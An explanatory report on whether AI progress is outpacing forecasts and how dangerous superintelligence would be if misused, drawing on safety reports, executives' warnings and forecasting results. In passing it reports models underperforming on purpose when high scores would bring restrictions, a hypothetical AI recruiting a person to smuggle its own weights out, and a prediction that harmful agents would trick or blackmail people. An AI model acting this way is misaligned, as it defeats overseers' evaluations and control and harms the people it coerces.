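# Is AI advancing faster than expected, and how dangerous would superintelligence be in the wrong hands?

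## What the two claims say and how to judge them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as translating a text, writing a program or planning an experiment. The most capable systems are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a contract, find a fault in computer code and answer questions about viruses. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these systems, known as frontier models. Two claims about AI often come up together. One is that it is advancing faster than people expected. The other is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, would be very dangerous in the hands of malicious or reckless people.

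Both claims have serious backing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, concluded that AI capabilities "are improving faster than many experts anticipated". In October 2025 a group that included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

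The two claims need separate tests because neither implies the other. Superintelligence could arrive later than every forecast and still be dangerous, or arrive early and do little harm.

### What "faster than expected" has to mean

To check whether something came faster than expected, a reader needs a named forecaster, the date of the forecast, the quantity forecast and the result. The sentence above from Bengio and colleagues names no forecaster, date or quantity, so nobody could verify it as it stands, though it may well be a fair summary.

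Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to a testable forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his prediction that AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if the current exponential trend continues, which he said was not certain. The prediction has a named forecaster and a rough date but no quantity. "Essentially everything" might or might not include plumbing, so two honest judges could disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

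Surveys of AI researchers use more exact questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses a survey in which the median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. A survey a year earlier had put that milestone at 2060, so something had evidently surprised the respondents. The shift shows that expectations changed, but we can't yet tell whether the new forecast is any better, because the milestone hasn't been reached.

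The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the same survey, the median answer for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation requires both machines that can do the work and businesses that adopt them. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. That is about as much as the shift between the two surveys, so comparisons over time are fair only where the question stayed the same.

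Few forecasts of this kind have come due, so it is hard to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Forecasts of nearer, narrower quantities, such as the best model's score on a particular exam at the end of a particular year, are more useful tests. Even then, one surprise proves little. Careful forecasters give a range, and a result near the top of it means progress was fast but doesn't make the forecast wrong. Counting only the forecasts that AI has beaten will also make AI seem ahead of expectations, even if the full record does not support that.

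### How the systems work

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts pieces of text, images or sound from what surrounds them, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the actual data and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This is repeated for billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful.

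The model then goes through further training, much of it by reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, a scoring process rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Sometimes the reward reflects the preferences of human raters. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the program runs. Developers also use this training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model may still have the knowledge needed to answer them.

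Models can also improve without any change to their weights if they use more computing power to work through a problem in steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains had come increasingly from this method and from training done after pretraining, while earlier gains had come mostly from larger pretraining runs. A forecaster who tracked only the size of pretraining runs would have missed some of the recent gains.

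An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or a store of notes. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding software performs it and returns the result. The model then chooses what to do next, and this continues until it finishes or gets stuck. Agents differ considerably from chatbots in how they can be misused, because an agent can attempt to break into a network rather than just explain how.

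Most figures about AI progress come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. A score can overstate a model's ability if the questions leaked into its training data or if real work is messier than the test. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, at a time when leading models could already pass medical exams. A score can also understate ability, as in some experiments where models did worse than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Sarma and colleagues note that top models often reach the ceiling of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, after which it can no longer measure progress.

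How people access a model matters as much as what it can do. When a company offers a model as a service, the weights stay on the company's computers. Users send requests, and the company can filter them, keep records, close accounts and fix faults for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them privately. A user with some skill can then retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Other arrangements fall in between, such as services that let customers adjust a model, and companies keep some models entirely to themselves.

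### Five steps from an ability to a disaster

"Dangerous in the wrong hands" describes a chain of events rather than a property of a machine: a system has a dangerous ability, a malicious person gets access to it, tries to use it, and succeeds, and defences fail to contain the damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly the same sequence as development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients.

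| Step | In the phishing case | What can break the chain here |
|---|---|---|
| A system has a dangerous ability | A model can write convincing, personalised emails | Developers decide against building the ability, or train the model to refuse |
| A malicious person gets it | The criminal gains access to the model | Gradual release, and removal of customers who break the rules |
| That person tries to use it | The criminal sends emails to a company's staff | Credible threats of punishment; staff contact details that are hard to find |
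| The attempt succeeds | An employee is fooled and the criminal reaches secret files | Staff training, warning tools, tight limits on who can open the files |
| Defences fail to contain it | The criminal sells an arms maker's designs to a foreign state | False documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust the haul |

The ability in the top row must add to what people could already do. This addition is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. A model that recites a textbook from the public library provides very little uplift.

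Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a similar chain to calculate expected yearly damage. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. With invented figures, if 100 gangs each make two attempts a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the damage rises to $40 million. Murray and colleagues object to treating a capability score as a measure of risk because the score bears on what a system can do, while the harm depends just as much on who attacks, how often and against whom.

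These averages suit frequent crimes such as ransomware better than rare catastrophes, where a single success may be too many. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner sets out the common argument along these lines in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*: enough people want to commit mass murder that some will try, society cannot reliably stop them, and one attack could kill thousands or millions. She thinks those premises are basically right. But the risk also depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. If every would-be attacker faces the same obstacle, such as laboratory work that none of them can do, the attempts fail together and their number hardly matters.

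### Whose hands

Different people face different obstacles to causing a catastrophe. Lone individuals usually lack skill, money and helpers, so the harm they could do depends almost entirely on how much of this an AI system could supply and whether they could get access to it. Criminal and terrorist groups have more of all three, but their aims differ. A criminal gang generally wants a continuing income, which gives it a reason to avoid the sort of catastrophe that a terrorist group might seek.

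Governments start from a far stronger position. Murray and colleagues rank cyber attackers from amateurs up to cyber-capable institutions running their highest-priority operations, and a state near the top of that scale already has experts, budgets and targets. AI may let it do more of what it does now, or do it with the consent of fewer people. The last case is the companies that build the systems. They have access before anyone else, including to versions without the public safeguards, so a malicious person running one would already have the ability.

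Amodei treats misuse by small actors separately from misuse by large ones. With small actors he worries mainly about biological and cyber weapons, and with large ones about AI-enabled totalitarianism. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, likewise lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a risk, and names politicians and the heads of AI companies as likely to hold most power over its development. Measures against small actors can increase this risk. Restricting a powerful model to very few people stops a lone attacker, but it also means more harm if those few people misuse it.

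### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system to cause it. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, makes a similar distinction based on whether the user or the AI has bad intent. It adds that real events can involve both, and gives the example of an AI system that has come to work against its developer and recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its weights out of the company.

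Their definition of misuse is too narrow for this question because it only counts harm that goes against the developer's intent. A company that used its own model to harm the public would not be misusing it under that definition. The broader definition covers that case. Recklessness is harder to classify, because a careless operator who lets an unreliable agent run a power grid intends no harm but makes loss of control possible.

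The distinction matters in practice because fixing one problem can worsen the other. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but it is also more useful to a user who wants to hurt people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse in this way, though they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle.

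### From today's models to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues require human-level performance at most economically valuable work, while Shah and colleagues plan for systems that equal the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is well beyond either level. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", while leaving legal definitions unchanged. A government document about "super intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the change has created uncertainty about what the term covers.

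Today's models outperform experts in some fields, including parts of mathematics, and fall short in others. Drawing conclusions about superintelligence from tests of these models requires assuming that general abilities will not jump suddenly so long as computing power, research effort and the other inputs grow gradually. Shah and colleagues call this assumption approximate continuity. If it holds, each generation of models gives some warning about the next. The warning may come only shortly beforehand, since AI that speeds up AI research could pass through several generations quickly. Shah and colleagues leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

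Evidence about how many people want to commit mass murder, or how slowly hospitals update their software, should carry over to superintelligence better than other evidence, because it is mostly about people and institutions. Evidence about AI ability carries over worst, and unevenly. If a present model can help a novice make a weapon, a much more capable one presumably could too, but a present model's failure is only weak evidence that a system able to find routes to harm no expert had thought of would also fail.

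### Why speed bears on danger

The two claims are linked mainly because defences take time to build. Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the period after it becomes clear that frontier models have or will soon have a dangerous ability, and before that ability is cheap and widespread. During this period, governments and companies can repair software, stockpile protective equipment and extend disease monitoring. The period ends because the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, where access controls could stop the spread.

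Fast progress and unexpected progress cause harm in different ways. Suppose that hospitals need four years to replace vulnerable software, and planners expect attackers to acquire a certain hacking ability in 2032, so the hospitals start in 2028. If the ability spreads in 2030, the hospitals will be exposed for two years. With an accurate forecast, they would have started earlier and avoided this. Very fast progress can cause harm even when everyone expects it, because several threats may arrive at once and require the same officials, engineers and money.

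*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The paper argues that this pace would be hard to manage because technology would speed up while human thought, negotiation and institutional timetables mostly would not.

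Defenders would also have AI, and the paper acknowledges that AI advisers might help them a good deal. How much this would offset attackers' advantage probably depends on the type of defence. AI can find a software flaw and write a fix within hours, but a vaccine must still go through trials and be manufactured, and a new law still needs majority support.

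## What senior technologists have said about powerful AI in the wrong hands

People in the technology industry worried about mass destruction by private individuals well before modern AI existed. Bill Joy, co-founder and then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, gave an early and detailed version of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three newer technologies: genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology (machinery at the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy thought the newer technologies would require only knowledge, so individuals and small groups could cause destruction on a scale that only states had managed before. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, engineered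 organisms and robots might also copy themselves and go on doing damage after their maker had stopped.

Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that humanity would give up research that is too dangerous. He rejected building defences instead because he expected them to come too late and to be about as dangerous as the threats. He admitted that enforcing relinquishment would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, since the same research has commercial uses. To show that relinquishment was possible, he pointed to the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The example is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

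Joy's essay treated AI mostly as a rival to humanity, but Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, put more stress on the people who would use it. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* reported that he was a vice president and engineering fellow at Google until he resigned in 2023. Prakash (2023) quoted his doubt that anyone could keep "bad actors" from misusing the technology, though he didn't specify in that remark who they were. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* reported that he particularly feared fake images and text, which could leave people unable to tell what was true. The pace of change also scared him, and he suggested projecting the previous five years' change forward. Gizmodo reported that he proposed some kind of global regulation. His warning was short and general, and its weight came mostly from his standing in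 the field.

### Terrorists, hostile states and whoever gets there first

Eric Schmidt, who held senior posts at Google and its parent company from 2001 to 2017, said in February 2025 that North Korea, Iran and Russia might misuse AI to create biological weapons. The BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'* also reported his fear of an "Osama Bin Laden" figure, a truly evil person who takes over some aspect of modern life and uses it to hurt innocent people. He wanted governments to oversee AI companies, though he warned that too much regulation would stifle the industry. He also supported American controls on exports of advanced chips.

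Schmidt's two fears call for different remedies. Export controls could slow a government that wants to train its own frontier model, but they would do little about a terrorist who rents a model from an American company or downloads an open-weight one. The states he named also have their own weapons scientists, so the same model would probably help them less than it would help an untrained terrorist. Schmidt later co-wrote a paper about rivalry between states over superintelligence, which Nolan (2025) described in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*.

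At a conference on bank regulation in July 2025, a guest asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, what kept him up at night. His first answer, recorded in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), was that "a bad guy gets superintelligence first" and misuses it before anyone else has a version powerful enough to defend with. He imagined an adversary of the United States designing a biological weapon, taking down the power grid, or breaking into the financial system and taking everyone's money.

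The danger in this scenario depends on how far the adversary's AI is ahead of everyone else's. If defenders had equally capable AI, they might find the weakness in the power grid first. Training a frontier model also takes enormous computing power, so an adversary who gets superintelligence first would almost certainly be a state, or someone who had stolen a model from a leading company, rather than a lone terrorist.

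Altman's only remedy in that answer was to keep warning people, and he complained that the world wasn't taking OpenAI seriously. The scenario suggests another remedy, that friendly developers stay ahead, which is also OpenAI's business plan. Altman said loss of control concerned him less than misuse, though he called it a very grave concern if it happened. He also worried that, even without malice, people could rely on AI so much that a president follows its advice without understanding it. Twenty-five years earlier, Joy had quoted a strikingly similar passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber.

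### Amodei's argument about ability and motive

The fullest argument came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in January 2026. Amodei assumed for the sake of argument that AI does what people tell it to do. He then asked what would happen if anyone could rent a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Killing on a very large scale takes both motive and ability.
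2. The few people with the ability rarely have the motive. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a promising career to lose.
3. AI could give the ability to people who lack it. Amodei has in mind more than a list of facts. He compares it to technical support, with the AI talking an ordinary person through a difficult process for weeks or months and helping whenever something goes wrong.
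4. The ability would therefore reach people who want to kill but lack the skill and discipline.
5. Across millions of people and several years, one of them would probably use it.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the link between ability and motive matters. Suppose 30,000 people in the world have the skill to make a biological weapon and one in a million of them would want to. The expected number of people both able and willing is 0.03. If AI extends the ability to 100 million people, and one in 100,000 of this less carefully selected group would want to use it, the expected number is 1,000. Most of them might never try, and many who tried would fail, but the number has risen more than 30,000-fold. The larger number of able people accounts for a factor of about 3,300, and the weaker link between ability and motive accounts for a factor of ten.

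Amodei accepts that skilled people sometimes kill. Kaczynski was a mathematician, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people in 1995 by releasing the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they could not make or obtain one.

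Amodei also replies to several objections. In 2023 sceptics told Anthropic that search engines already supplied all the necessary information. Amodei says this was never true of practical know-how, and that by the end of the year models were providing more help than a search could on some steps. Sceptics then argued that models could not help with the whole process. He answers that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the original likelihood, because a very small chance would still be small after doubling. Others say society should instead stop suppliers from selling dangerous DNA. Amodei supports compulsory screening of orders, but notes that in one test 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

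Amodei takes most seriously the objection that few violent people would choose this method. A contagious weapon might infect its maker, can't easily be aimed at particular victims, and takes months of patient work. He says he would bet against an attack happening immediately after one became widely possible. But he replies that ideologically driven terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, do have the patience. This changes the argument somewhat, because it began with disturbed individuals who lack skill, while an organised group may already have trained members and money. To show that AI makes such a group more dangerous, researchers would have to measure how much it helps people with some expertise, as well as novices.

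Amodei says companies should train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate systems that detect and block dangerous answers. He says governments should start by requiring companies to disclose risks and safety practices, then add narrower rules when the evidence supports them. He thinks it may soon be time for a law specifically on biological weapons. He also wants better disease detection, air purification and faster vaccines, but he expects less from these because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defending against it takes organisation.

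Even so, he says people should worry "likely substantially more" about someone using AI to seize power, probably a large and established actor, than about terrorists. Today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, but AI might remove that limit.

### Misuse or loss of control

Some of the best-known warnings of 2026 are about losing control of AI rather than its misuse. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the post had more than 8 million views within half a day. Wang doubted that humanity could control unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI without limits. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reported that he had the same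 doubt about systems a thousand times more capable than people in every field. A well-meaning operator would face this danger as much as a criminal would.

Wang proposed rejecting the idea that this path is inevitable. He pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model for months, and to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to go to serving customers instead of to AI that improves itself. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta also says it wants to give everyone their own superintelligence, which suggests that malicious users are not its main fear.

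OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also mainly concerned with loss of control. In September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared minimum safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

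But Pachocki also described how misuse could turn into loss of control. If someone trains and instructs a very capable agent to do harm, he expects it to go beyond what that person intended and perhaps behave far more maliciously. It might trick, bargain with or blackmail other people into helping. If he is right, a gang that wanted only a ransom might not be able to keep its agent to that. He presented this as a prediction and gave no experiment to support it. He also mentioned more familiar kinds of misuse, including engineered pathogens and the concentration of power in a few people with a large computer.

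Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNN in June 2025 that he worried more about powerful AI in the hands of bad actors than about job losses. He wanted to restrict bad actors' access while keeping the technology available for good purposes, and called for international agreement on how to do it. In other interviews he has raised both this risk and the risk that increasingly independent systems escape human control.

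Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that cheap AI and synthetic biology would give small groups destructive power once limited to states. His remedy was "containment", a mixture of technical safeguards, regulation and treaties. In November 2026 he joined an argument about control rather than misuse. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) had reported on a debate over whether people should willingly let AI take over. Amodei called the suggestion that he favoured this "absurd". He said that letting AI govern would be a terrible idea, but that letting it drive a car or design a drug was a different matter. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Suleyman sided with Amodei.

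### The dissenters

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, became the most prominent critic of these warnings in September 2026. He said there was a 0% chance that AI would end the world by 2030. He called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reported that he also called them a distraction, and Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quoted him as saying that they "are hurtful". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reported that Huang wanted to apply existing laws to misconduct before writing new ones for AI.

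Huang's 0% doesn't contradict much of the misuse argument, because a pandemic that killed ten million people would be one of the worst events in history but wouldn't end the world by 2030. He also didn't treat AI as harmless. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that he had told labs a few weeks earlier to pace themselves if they felt out of control. Nvidia was also taking steps in October to prevent break-ins by AI agents, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026). These positions are compatible if Huang thinks AI can cause serious but limited damage.

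Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, disagrees for technical reasons. He has long argued that language models have a poor grasp of the physical world, and that researchers will need a different design to reach human-level intelligence. He also thinks intelligence does not by itself bring a desire to dominate. He has defended open-weight models because he thinks good AI, if widely available, would defeat the bad AI of a few malicious users. That argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for pathogens, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software fix.

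The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport claims in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Models already outperform experts in parts of mathematics, which makes his claim harder to defend, though success in one field doesn't establish that the same methods will work in all of them. Even if Newport is right, that wouldn't refute Amodei's misuse argument, which requires only a system that can guide an attacker through one dangerous process.

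In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen agreed that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. He argued that most of those things are already crimes, that governments should use AI to prevent them, and that banning the technology would be futile because the mathematics and code are public. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI while the West held back. He was much more dismissive of loss of control, because he regards AI as a tool with no wishes of its own. So on misuse, he disagrees with Amodei mostly about the scale of the harm and whether existing law is enough. Prosecution deters thieves fairly well, but it is less likely to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and it comes too late for the victims of a pandemic.

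### How much weight the testimony deserves

These speakers know things that outsiders don't. Pachocki based his forecast of continued rapid progress on OpenAI's internal results, and Amodei has seen Anthropic's tests of its models on weapons knowledge. Schmidt left Google's parent company in 2017, so he is less likely to know what current labs have built. But running an AI company doesn't give anyone special knowledge of how terrorists choose their methods or how well hospitals would handle an outbreak. Amodei is speaking outside his field when he says that potentially many people would kill millions if it were easy.

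Altman's most useful warning at the Federal Reserve was probably about voice authentication, a much smaller problem than superintelligence. He said some financial institutions still accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity for large transfers, although AI could already imitate voices well enough to defeat the check. A bank could test that within days and change its procedure. By contrast, neither his superintelligence scenario nor Schmidt's "Bin Laden scenario" included a date, a probability or a particular adversary.

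Other speakers committed themselves to something events can check:

| Speaker | Statement | When it comes due |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, April 2000 | Mass-produced machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day are likely | 2030 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may be only one to two years from building its own next generation | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | New systems are likely to bring jumps in ability at least as large as recent ones | The next few years |
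| Huang, September 2026 | AI will not end the world by 2030 | End of 2030 |

Every prediction except Huang's is about the technology itself, so even if the others all came true, we would learn little about how many people will misuse it. Huang's will probably come true, but that won't show he was right about the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe by 2031 were 5%, the world would still have a 95% chance of avoiding one, and he would appear to have been right. For the same reason, a few years without a biological attack would not prove Amodei wrong.

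The speakers' earlier predictions give some reason to treat their warnings with caution. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still training them. Joy thought knowledge alone would make mass destruction possible, yet in the 26 years since his essay no individual or small group has caused it with an engineered organism. He gave no date, so this doesn't prove him wrong, but it suggests that practical skill is a larger obstacle than he thought. That makes Amodei's claim that AI can supply this skill especially important.

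### Whether the warnings serve the speakers

Critics often say that AI companies warn about their products to make them seem powerful, or to obtain rules that hold back competitors. Andreessen made the second charge in 2023 with an old comparison to Prohibition, which benefited both sincere Baptists and profit-seeking bootleggers. He cast the chief executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. Huang has also questioned their motives, and the headline of Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, is a version of the charge. The Guardian's *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear* (2025) observed that Altman presented his company as indispensable in the same speech where he warned of hostile nations with AI weapons.

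AI companies have begun to raise this concern about each other. In his November post, Amodei accused some rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" over human control of AI. The post also discussed possible limits on recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported the post alongside Anthropic's statement that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's codebase in September and was speeding up work on the next model.

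A warning that goes against the speaker's own interests is better evidence of sincerity than one that helps sell a product. Silicon Republic's *The ‘godfather of AI’ quits Google to speak of future dangers* reported that Hinton gave up a senior job so that he could speak without considering the effect on Google. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly, which doesn't fit well with either a grudge or a sales pitch. Joy was asking for limits on research that his own industry might have profited from. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him publicly while still working there, which is unlikely to have been planned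 as marketing.

The evidence for the charge about favourable rules is mixed. The transparency laws that Anthropic supported exempt smaller companies, so they would do little to hold back start-ups. But Amodei says classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he worries that large competitors will remove theirs to save money. A law against that would spare Anthropic a disadvantage. It could easily serve the public too, because it might be the only way to keep the safeguards in place when the company that drops them saves money and the public bears the risk.

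The dissenters also have a financial stake in the debate. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and LeCun has started a company to pursue his alternative to language models. None of this settles who is right, since people can profit from claims that are true.

OpenAI is the hardest case because its actions don't match its statements. On the day Pachocki called for slowdowns, OpenAI published a second post about how AI was accelerating the company's research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Both appeared three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Pachocki argues that OpenAI must work on self-improving AI to stay at the frontier, and that it needs strong models to defend against dangerous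 ones. Either a sincere company in a race or a cynical one might act this way, so we can't tell which OpenAI is from its conduct alone. Coxon, who had seen the race from inside Anthropic, decided not to take part in it.

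## Checking past forecasts of AI progress against what happened

Most of the executives' statements are too vague to score, but several groups have collected forecasts that anyone can check, with deadlines and rules for judging the outcome that were set in advance. These groups count both overestimates and underestimates of progress.

The right measure of error depends on what people forecast. For a probability, it is the chance they gave to what happened, so someone who gave 9% to an event that occurred did better than someone who gave 2%. For a date, it is how many months or years before or after that date the event happened. For a growing quantity such as revenue, the fairest measure is usually the actual growth rate divided by the forecast rate, because a gap of $14 billion means little unless you know the starting point.

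### The 2022 tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month forecasting tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The tournament had four stages and rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

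The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been resolved. Four of these were about AI. Three concerned scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

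A forecaster who gives events a 2.3% chance should expect about one in 43 of them to happen. Four surprises are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one, but they aren't four independent failures, because the same unexpected improvement in language models probably caused them all. The Olympiad result also favours the experts over the superforecasters by nearly four to one, since the experts gave it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

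On the full set of 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. This is partly because experts expected more technological change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

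Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

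### A survey of people close to the field

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast the following year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed the answers of 421 people. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
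|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning engineering, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
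| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on two. They were furthest off on hacking. Based on the reasons some forecasters gave, Epoch AI suggests that they paid too little attention to the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The OSWorld comparison is less reliable than the others because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

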